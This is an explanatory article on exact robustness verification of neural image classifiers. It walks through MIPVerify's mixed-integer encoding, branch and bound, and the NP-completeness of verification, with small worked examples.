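# Exact local robustness verification of image classifiers: how MIPVerify works and what it costs

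## What does it mean to verify a classifier exactly at one image?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science in which researchers prove statements about how a trained network behaves over a whole set of inputs. The most studied networks are image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "7" or "truck". Pixel changes that a person would barely notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Testing finds many such failures, but ruling them all out takes a proof, because even a small neighbourhood of one picture contains more variants than anyone could test.

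*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, an open-source tool that takes one picture and a limit on how much it can be changed. Given enough time, the tool returns either a proof that no allowed change makes the classifier mislabel the picture or an example of an allowed change that does. The paper's measurements date from 2017 to 2019.

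### The classifier and the allowed changes

The network takes a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture is a list of 784 numbers. A layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Each neuron then applies the function max(x, 0), called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Convolutional layers slide one small grid of weights across the picture, which is also a linear operation and can be written as a matrix multiplication.

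The ReLUs make exact verification difficult because each combination of "on" and "off" neurons has its own linear map, and the worst change to a picture could occur under any of them. If the network had no ReLUs, its layers would collapse into a single linear map, and finding the worst change would take one line of arithmetic per label.

Given a picture x with correct label y and a number epsilon, an allowed perturbation of x is any picture x′ whose pixel values are between 0 and 1 and each within epsilon of the corresponding value in x. Without the restriction to valid pixel values, this set is a box that mathematicians call the l-infinity ball of radius epsilon, because the l-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest difference at any single pixel. At epsilon 0.1 on MNIST, all 784 pixels may change at once, each independently, by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

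The classifier is *locally robust* at x if it gives the label y to every picture in that box. A picture in the box that gets any other label is an adversarial example. A classifier that mislabels x itself is therefore not locally robust at x. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that every picture in the box get the same label as x, even if that label is wrong.

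Robustness comes down to one number. Write f_j(x′) for the score of label j at the picture x′. The margin is the correct label's score minus the best score among its rivals:

margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_j(x′), where j runs over all labels other than y.

When the margin is positive, the classifier outputs the correct label. It is therefore locally robust at x exactly when the *smallest* margin over the box is positive, and verification means finding the sign of that minimum.

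A proof is local because it covers only one picture and one box around it. It doesn't cover another photograph of the same digit, or even the same digit shifted two pixels to the left, since a shift changes some pixels by far more than 0.1.

### Two queries

A verifier can determine whether the classifier is locally robust at this picture for a given epsilon. If it isn't, the verifier returns an adversarial example. A verifier can also find the picture's *critical radius*, the smallest epsilon at which an adversarial example exists.

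A tool that answers the yes-or-no query can also find the critical radius by binary search. An adversarial example in a small box also lies in every larger one, so the answer is "yes" up to the critical radius and "no" from there on. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* with Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier. They started with one distance known to be safe (zero) and one known to be unsafe (from an ordinary attack), then narrowed the gap query by query until it fell below 0.001. MIPVerify can also skip the search and minimise the distance directly.

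Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched over 200 candidate radii for MNIST networks. Eight queries should always suffice for this, but in practice they needed 12.68 on average and 74 in the worst case. Some queries ran out of memory or hit the one-hour limit, and the search had to work around the radii left without a result.

Running the yes-or-no query on every picture in a test set gives the network's adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test pictures at which it is locally robust. The remaining share is the adversarial error. The critical radii are more informative because they give the adversarial accuracy at every epsilon. Bosman and colleagues argue for reporting their whole distribution. Two networks with the same adversarial accuracy at one epsilon can differ a good deal in how much more change to the pictures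 they would tolerate.

### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete verifiers

The fastest way to study robustness is to attack the network. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the benchmark. PGD starts at a random point in the box and computes which direction to change each pixel to increase the network's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the correct label. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, returns any pixel that has left the box to the edge, and repeats.

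If PGD finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by running the picture through the network and seeing the wrong label. If PGD finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Carlini and colleagues then found such points on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In many instances, the true nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original than the best one found by a strong gradient attack, because the attack had stopped at a local minimum.

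Random sampling works no better. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if bad pictures fill a share p of the box, N independent random draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, a million draws have a 99.9% chance of missing every bad picture.

An incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it, then computes a lower bound on the margin over the larger set. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the offending point may be an output that no real picture produces. An incomplete verifier therefore proves some pictures safe and answers "unknown" for the rest, however long it runs.

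An attack and an incomplete verifier together give upper and lower bounds on robustness. For a test set, as Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the share of images proven robust is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, and the share that survives attack is an upper bound. In their opening MNIST example, one incomplete verifier certified 22% of images and two combined certified 36%, while the upper bound was 48%. A critical radius can be bounded the same way, but the two bounds can be very far apart. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified lower bound was less than half the true value.

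Given enough time, a *complete* verifier settles every query with a proof or an adversarial example. Completeness is different from *soundness*, which the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines as never reporting that a property holds when it does not. Incomplete verifiers are normally sound too, but they can leave queries undecided.

### What exactness adds

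Tjeng and colleagues were the first to close the bracket and get an exact answer for an MNIST classifier at epsilon 0.1. The network had two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLUs. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained it specifically to score well on their own incomplete verifier, which favored the earlier certificate.

| Method (measurements of 2017–2019) | Adversarial error at least | Adversarial error at most |
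|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 4.11% | – |
| Best earlier certificate | – | 5.82% |
| MIPVerify with Gurobi, a commercial solver | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| MIPVerify with Cbc, an open-source solver | 4.30% | 4.82% |
| MIPVerify with GLPK, an open-source solver | 3.50% | 7.30% |

The MNIST test set has 10,000 pictures, so these percentages translate into counts. The exact figure is 438 failures. PGD had missed 27 of them, and the earlier certificate had left 144 perfectly robust pictures under suspicion. (Of the 438, the network got 189 wrong with no perturbation at all.)

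A gap of under two percentage points is small enough for a rough idea of this one network, but it matters when comparing training methods, which often differ by less. If we know only that two networks each have an adversarial error between 4.11% and 5.82%, we can't tell which is more robust. The gap also widens for larger perturbations. On a network of the same design, trained for and tested at epsilon 0.4, PGD found errors for 39.22% of pictures, and the earlier certificate gave an upper bound of 62.49%. The exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack had missed about a fifth of the failures.

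The last two rows of the table show the effect of a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds per image. Gurobi finished every image within that limit. GLPK, working on the same network, ran out of time on almost 4% of them, so it produced a bracket instead of an exact answer, and that bracket was wider than the one the exact answer was meant to replace. A complete verifier with a time limit is in effect an incomplete one, except that it can resolve more images if given more time.

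Sometimes a verifier would need much more time to reach an answer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from PGD and found that a strong attack at epsilon 0.1 failed on 98.97% of test images. Their complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. They trained a second network of the same architecture to be easy to verify. The attack failed on 98.27% of images for this network, and the verifier proved robustness for 98.26%. The first network may well be more robust, but the verifier could not show it within the time limit.

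### Integer programs and branch and bound

MIPVerify uses a general-purpose optimisation solver to get exact answers. A linear program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, and solvers handle very large ones quickly. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1, which makes the problem far harder in general. Dropping that requirement gives the *LP relaxation*. The relaxation allows every solution of the MILP and some extra ones, so its minimum is never higher than the MILP's and gives a lower bound that is quick to compute.

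A small example shows how a solver uses it. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, with 2a + 2b ≤ 3. Is 4 − 3a − 3b always positive? It is, because the constraint forbids a = b = 1, so the true minimum is 1. But the LP relaxation allows fractions, and a = 1 with b = ½ gives −0.5, which settles nothing. *Branch and bound* therefore splits the problem into cases:

- With b = 0, the relaxation's minimum is 1. That is positive, so the solver discards the case.
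- With b = 1, the relaxation picks a = ½ and again gives −0.5, so the solver splits once more. Setting a = 0 gives 1, and setting a = 1 breaks the constraint.

Solving five linear programs has now closed every case and proved the answer. Each case, including the original problem, is a *node* of the search tree. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that the lowest bound among the nodes is always a valid bound for the whole problem, so a search that stops early still provides a valid bound.

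In verification, the solver minimises the margin, and each 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU is on or off. The solver can stop early, either with a proof once every remaining bound is positive or with an adversarial example as soon as it finds one.

Many newer complete verifiers keep the search but replace the LP relaxation with another incomplete method, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) work through a toy case in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. For the full problem, the incomplete method returns a bound of −2.1 and a counterexample that proves false when they run it through the network. They split the problem on the sign of one ReLU's input, and each half gives another false counterexample. Splitting both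 halves again gives four cases. Two have a bound of 0.4 and are proved, one has a bound of −0.3 and gives another false counterexample, and the last has a bound of −1.4 and gives a real counterexample, which ends the search.

Splitting always works eventually, because once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and the bound is exact. But n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases, so a complete verifier finishes in reasonable time only when its bounds eliminate most branches near the top of the search tree.

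## Why can no known method be fast in every case?

Fixing every ReLU as on or off makes a network linear, which removes the hard part of verification. Each choice also adds a linear constraint, because an "on" ReLU's input must be at least zero and an "off" ReLU's input must be at most zero. Finding the smallest margin then takes one linear program per rival label.

Such a list of on-or-off choices is an *activation pattern*, and exact verification is slow because there can be so many patterns. A ReLU is *stable* if its input provably keeps one sign over the box of allowed perturbations, so its choice is fixed. Each *unstable* ReLU can double the number of patterns, so k of them allow up to 2^k.

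| Unstable ReLUs | Patterns, at most | Time at a million patterns per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 300 | 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^76 years |

A network with 300 ReLUs is not large. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 45 networks of that size, which were built as a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They could do this because a verifier rarely has to check every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs.

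### Impossible patterns and skipped patterns

Many patterns never occur. Take a network with one input and a single layer of 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches at one point on the line, and 300 points divide a line into at most 301 intervals, so at most 301 of the 2^300 patterns can occur. With more inputs, the switching points become lines, planes or hyperplanes. The number of pieces into which n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space grows no faster than n^d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this classical result to analyse verification. For 50 ReLUs fed directly by five inputs, the exact maximum is 2,369,936 patterns out of about 10^15.

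This helps much less with images. An MNIST image gives the network 784 inputs, and all 2^k patterns can occur in a layer of k ReLUs if k is no larger than the number of inputs.

A verifier can also skip patterns that do occur. In branch and bound, a node that fixes ten of 50 unstable ReLUs covers 2^40 patterns, about a trillion, and the verifier can discard them all with a single good bound. Reluplex avoids splitting by starting from values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and repairing the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs. Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more.

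### The NP-completeness theorem

These savings depend on the network, and there is strong reason to think no method can obtain them every time. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies a given list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Searching for an adversarial example is a special case of this problem, in which the box is the input constraint and the output constraint is that this rival label scores at least as high as the correct one.

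NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can *solve* in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so no complete verifier can settle every query in polynomial time. (Proving robustness means establishing a "no", which strictly speaking puts it in the mirror-image class coNP. A fast algorithm for either version would also solve the other.)

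Katz and colleagues used the adversarial example itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this argument didn't limit how many digits the example might need. They closed this gap by using the activation pattern as the certificate instead, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked with a linear program. Their argument also shows that the ReLUs make the problem hard, since verification takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs they have.

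### Turning a logic formula into a network

The other half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into verification. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false and clauses that join up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. If a verifier could answer every query in polynomial time, it could be used to solve 3-SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

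*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes how to build such networks as test cases, known as the SAT ReLU benchmark. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause becomes one ReLU:

ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's terms), where a negated variable x counts as 1 − x.

With inputs of 0 or 1, this ReLU outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Consider the formula

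(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b).

Its three clause neurons are ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus their sum. When each input is 0 or 1, y₁ therefore equals 1 only if every clause is true.

| a | b | ReLU(1 − a − b) | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
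| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The only satisfying assignment is a = 0, b = 1, and among the first four rows, y₁ is 1 only for that assignment. But y₁ is also 1 when both inputs are ½, which is neither true nor false. This would make the translation incorrect. For example, adding a fourth clause, (a or not b), makes the formula unsatisfiable, yet (½, ½) still gives y₁ = 1.

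The second output, y₂, excludes such points. It is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above that, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some choice of inputs gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

Katz and colleagues had tried to force inputs towards 0 or 1 with a different expression, but it doesn't work. They required ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) to be at most δ, for some tiny δ. Every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition. Sälzer and Lange pointed out the example x = 2δ, which makes the sum zero. They also supplied a correct replacement, so the theorem still holds.

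The benchmark also passes each x through its own ReLU, which leaves x unchanged but gives the whole layer the same form. A formula with v variables and c clauses therefore becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden ReLUs and two outputs. The four-clause example needs eight hidden ReLUs. Two are stable because their inputs are simply a and b, which are never negative. The other six could have 64 patterns, but their switching lines cut the square of possible inputs into eight triangles, so only eight patterns occur. In general, each input can lie above or below ½ independently of the others, so a formula with v variables produces at least 2^v patterns.

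The benchmark can expose verifiers that give wrong answers, because whoever generates a formula knows whether it is satisfiable. To make an unsatisfiable formula, the generator starts with the contradiction "a and not a". It then repeatedly replaces a clause with two copies, adding "or b" to one and "or not b" to the other. Two such steps produce the four-clause example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

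### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even when each constraint bounds only a single input or output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they use 2n + m ReLUs to compute

N(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ (clause neurons),

where each |xᵢ − ½| is ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½). The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and any false clause then pulls the total down. N(x) therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In a separate theorem, they showed that hardness persists when all weights and biases come from just three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. That construction needs eight layers.

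We can extend this result from N(x) to local robustness with a two-label classifier in which the correct label always scores n/2 and the other label scores N(x). On a uniformly grey picture, with every pixel at ½, N(x) is 0, so the classifier is right by a margin of n/2. At epsilon ½, the box around this picture contains every valid picture, and the margin drops to zero somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If a tie counts as a failure, deciding whether this classifier is locally robust means solving 3-SAT.

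An epsilon of ½ is very large, but verification is still hard in the worst case when the box is small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard over any input region that has an interior. Every box with a positive epsilon has an interior, once any pixels fixed to a single value are set aside.

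Having few inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per layer, a program can enumerate all the linear pieces in roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, which is polynomial in n if d and ℓ are fixed. Froese and colleagues proved that this enumeration is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. They also proved that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth is unlimited. A layer can fold the input line in half, so the number of pieces can double with every layer.

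### Approximating the critical radius

A rough estimate of the critical radius would be enough for many purposes, but even approximation can be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* for the l1 distance, which adds up the changes at all pixels. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest adversarial l1 change within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the factor is close to ln n for large networks. For the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, ln n is about 8.5, although the theorem describes growth with n and doesn't apply to any one size.

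The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Weng and colleagues give the network one input per set and make its output positive only if the sets whose inputs are near 1 cover every element. Starting from an all-zero input, the l1 distance to the nearest adversarial example is roughly the number of sets needed. Other researchers had shown that this number is hard to approximate within a factor of ln n.

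The argument doesn't work for the l-infinity distance that defines epsilon, because switching on all the inputs gives the same l-infinity distance as switching on one. The grey-picture classifier gives a cruder result for l-infinity. Its critical radius is ½ if the formula is satisfiable, and no valid picture changes its classification if the formula is unsatisfiable. An algorithm that approximated the critical radius within any fixed factor would have to distinguish these cases, and so would solve 3-SAT.

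Tight bounds on the scores are also hard to compute in the worst case. Froese and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor. Incomplete verifiers can still quickly produce valid and often useful bounds. But if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee that its bounds are within a given factor of the true maximum on every network.

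### What the theorems leave open

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but this was still unproved in June 2026. That month, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) said that people attempting a proof would not even manage to rule out a quadratic-time algorithm for SAT, which should be far easier. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time verifier exists, though it might still be too slow to use.

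Even if P ≠ NP, the theorems only rule out a method that is fast on *every* network. They give no run time for a particular network, and their proofs use networks that encode logic formulas rather than networks trained on images.

Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make verification easy in general, so the hard cases don't all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The proof adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. The network encodes a formula with m clauses that is either satisfiable or far from it, meaning that every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is then at least m/60 above or below the threshold, and the noise changes the verdict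 with probability at most e^(−m/8). So no complete verifier can have polynomial expected run time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time. Soltanalian notes that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that Reluplex could take a few hours on one query for a collision-avoidance network, which is far less than 2^300 steps would take. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness queries on image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. A leading verifier settled 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. The same time limit had been too short for Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network. NP-completeness applies equally to both kinds of network, so it can't explain the difference.

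## What does MIPVerify do for one image?

For each image and each epsilon, MIPVerify first identifies ReLUs that are always active or always inactive and labels that can be ruled out. It then passes the rest of the problem to a MILP solver. Much of the difference between easy and hard queries comes from how many ReLUs and labels a verifier can resolve this way before it starts to search.

A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand. The picture is (0.5, 0.5). The correct label always scores 0.25, and its only rival scores

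ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both ReLUs receive 0 for the original image, so the rival class scores 0 and the classifier is correct by a margin of 0.25. MIPVerify checks whether changes of at most 0.1 per pixel can eliminate that margin.

### The allowed pictures

MIPVerify starts by running the unchanged picture through the network. If the network already gets it wrong, there is nothing left to search for.

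Otherwise, each pixel becomes a variable limited to its range in the box of allowed perturbations. At epsilon 0.1, a black pixel can range from 0 to 0.1, and both pixels in the example can range from 0.4 to 0.6.

In Tjeng and colleagues' method, the set of allowed pictures can be a box or any other union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. For instance, MIPVerify can search over all the ways of blurring a picture with a small filter.

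### Bounds on every neuron

MIPVerify then works through the network layer by layer. For each ReLU, it computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to do this. The upper bound on a weighted sum uses the top of the range for every input with a positive weight and the bottom for every input with a negative weight. The lower bound does the reverse. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The other sum, x₁ + x₂ − 1, has the same bounds.

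Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer because the pixels vary independently. Its bounds are looser for deeper layers because their inputs depend on one another. MIPVerify can tighten these looser bounds by solving an optimisation problem for each neuron, but this takes longer.

The bounds put each ReLU into one of three groups:

- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always off, and MIPVerify replaces its output with 0.
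- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on, and MIPVerify replaces its output with z.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and needs a 0-or-1 variable.

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. If the picture were (0.2, 0.5), both sums would range from −0.5 to −0.1, so both ReLUs would be off throughout the box. The rival would then always score 0, and the proof would be complete.

### Encoding an unstable ReLU

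Let y be the output of an unstable ReLU. MIPVerify adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

1. y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
2. y ≥ z
3. y ≤ u·a
4. y ≥ 0

Together they force y to equal max(z, 0), as a proof by cases shows.

If a = 0, constraint 3 becomes y ≤ 0, so constraint 4 leaves only y = 0. Constraint 2 then requires z ≤ 0. Constraint 1 becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l.

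If a = 1, constraint 1 becomes y ≤ z. Together with constraint 2, this means y = z. Constraint 4 then requires z ≥ 0. Constraint 3 becomes y ≤ u, which already holds because z is at most u.

The solver can therefore choose a = 0 only when z ≤ 0 and a = 1 only when z ≥ 0. At z = 0 it can choose either value, and y is 0 in both cases.

Any valid l and u make this encoding exact. Tighter ones help because of what happens when the solver drops the whole-number requirement.

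### What the LP relaxation allows

In the LP relaxation, a can be any number from 0 to 1. To see which values of y this allows, multiply constraint 1 by u and constraint 3 by −l. Both multipliers are positive, so the inequalities keep their direction:

u·y ≤ u(z − l) + u·l·a

−l·y ≤ −u·l·a

Adding them cancels the terms in a and leaves (u − l)y ≤ u(z − l), or

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Every y that satisfies this, y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 is possible, because setting a = y/u then meets all four constraints.

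On a graph of y against z, the new upper limit is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The relaxation allows every point in the triangle between them, which is why Liu and colleagues call it the triangle relaxation. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). For the ReLUs in the example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.1.

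The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so linear constraints can't give a smaller region if l and u are all we know about z. But z is a weighted sum of earlier values, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that further constraints can use this.

### Labels that cannot win

MIPVerify also computes bounds on the scores. If a label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, the classifier can never output the first label, so MIPVerify drops it. If this removes every wrong label, the picture is robust and MIPVerify doesn't need to run the solver.

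How often this works varies widely between networks. Between 2017 and 2019, Tjeng and colleagues tested MNIST networks at epsilon 0.1. They could eliminate an average of 6.57 labels per image on a network with 4,804 ReLUs trained by Kolter and Wong, and 3.14 on a network with the same architecture trained on PGD examples. They could eliminate none on a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, trained with a different certificate.

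If several wrong labels remain, the program needs another encoding to represent the highest of their scores. Max-pooling layers use the same encoding because they keep only the largest value from each small block of neurons.

Suppose y is the maximum of several inputs zᵢ, each with bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. MIPVerify first discards any input whose upper bound is no higher than the largest of the lower bounds. Each remaining input gets a 0-or-1 variable aᵢ, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. For every remaining input, the program requires

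y ≥ zᵢ and y ≤ zᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the *other* inputs.

If aᵢ = 1, the two constraints give y = zᵢ. Since y must also be at least as large as every other input, zᵢ is the maximum. If aᵢ = 0, another input is the maximum, so y is at most Uᵢ. The right-hand side of the second constraint is at least Uᵢ because zᵢ ≥ lᵢ, so the constraint doesn't restrict y any further.

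For example, a block of four neurons might have values that range from 0 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.5, 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6. The third is always at least 0.4, so the first can never be the maximum. The other three each get a 0-or-1 variable. The upper constraint for the third is y ≤ z₃ + 0.2(1 − a₃), where 0.2 is the highest value any other neuron can reach, 0.6, minus the third's lowest value, 0.4.

### Solving the two-pixel example

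MIPVerify's complete program has a solution exactly when some allowed picture gives a wrong label a score at least as high as the correct label's. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that there is no solution is a proof of robustness. The solver can discard a search node as soon as the node's relaxation has no solution, which happens exactly when the node's lower bound on the margin is positive.

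In the two-pixel example, interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU's output by 0.2 and the rival's score by 0.4. The resulting lower bound on the margin, 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, is negative, so it does not prove robustness. No picture reaches this bound, because the first ReLU outputs 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4) and the second only at (0.6, 0.6). Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, although both depend on x₂.

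The LP relaxation keeps track of x₂. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper limit on each ReLU is y ≤ ½(z + 0.2). Adding the two limits gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) + ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 0.2) = x₁ − 0.3.

The x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the rival's score is at most 0.3 and the margin is at least −0.05. This bound is better than −0.15 but still negative.

One picture that gives this bound is (0.6, 0.5). Both ReLUs receive 0.1 there, but the relaxation allows each an output of 0.15 by setting a to ¾, partway between off and on. The real network gives the rival class a score of 0.2 at this picture, so the correct class still wins by 0.05.

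The solver therefore has to branch. Suppose it starts with the first ReLU.

If this ReLU is off, y₁ = 0 and only the second ReLU contributes. Its output is at most ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05 and the solver can discard this case.

If the first ReLU is on, y₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, but the second ReLU still has only its relaxed limit. The rival's score is then at most

(x₁ − x₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.4,

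which reaches 0.3 at (0.6, 0.4). The bound on the margin is −0.05 again, so the solver has to split this case on the second ReLU. If the second ReLU is off, the rival scores x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If it is on, the rival scores 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 0.2. Both cases have a margin of at least 0.05, and the proof is complete after five nodes.

| Node | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Lower bound on the margin | Outcome |
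|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undecided | undecided | −0.05 | split |
| 2 | off | undecided | 0.05 | discard |
| 3 | on | undecided | −0.05 | split |
| 4 | on | off | 0.05 | discard |
| 5 | on | on | 0.05 | discard |

The smallest margin in the box is exactly 0.05, and the classifier reaches it at (0.6, 0.5), among other pictures.

The same arithmetic works for other values of epsilon (ε) up to 0.5. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2ε to 2ε. Interval arithmetic bounds the rival's score by 4ε, the LP relaxation bounds it by 3ε, and the true maximum is 2ε.

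| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness for epsilon below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.25 − 4ε | 0.0625 |
| LP relaxation | 0.25 − 3ε | 0.0833 |
| Branch and bound | 0.25 − 2ε | 0.125 |

When epsilon is below 0.0625, interval arithmetic eliminates the rival label before the solver starts. Between 0.0625 and 0.0833, one linear program is enough. The proof requires branching only between 0.0833 and 0.125. Above 0.125 there are adversarial examples, such as (0.63, 0.5) at epsilon 0.13, where the rival label scores 0.26.

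Larger networks often fall into the easy ranges too. On Kolter and Wong's network at epsilon 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found the solver settled over 95% of the test images without branching. The hardest took 1,387 nodes.

At epsilon 0.125, the two labels tie at the input (0.625, 0.5). According to MIPVerify's *Single Image* page, the software accepts ties as adversarial examples, which matches the definition of local robustness as a strictly positive margin. A user can also require the wrong label to lead by a minimum amount. With a required lead of 0.01, the closest adversarial example in the two-pixel network would be at epsilon 0.13.

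### Finding the critical radius

To find the critical radius, MIPVerify keeps the constraints on the network and scores and minimises the distance from the original picture. For the l-infinity distance, it adds one variable e and requires, for every pixel i,

e ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and e ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The solver minimises e, which pushes it down to the largest change at any pixel.

For the l1 distance, each pixel gets a variable dᵢ with the same two constraints, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. For the l2 (straight-line) distance, the solver minimises the sum of the squared changes. This requires no extra variables, but the objective is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs. None of the three distances adds any 0-or-1 variables.

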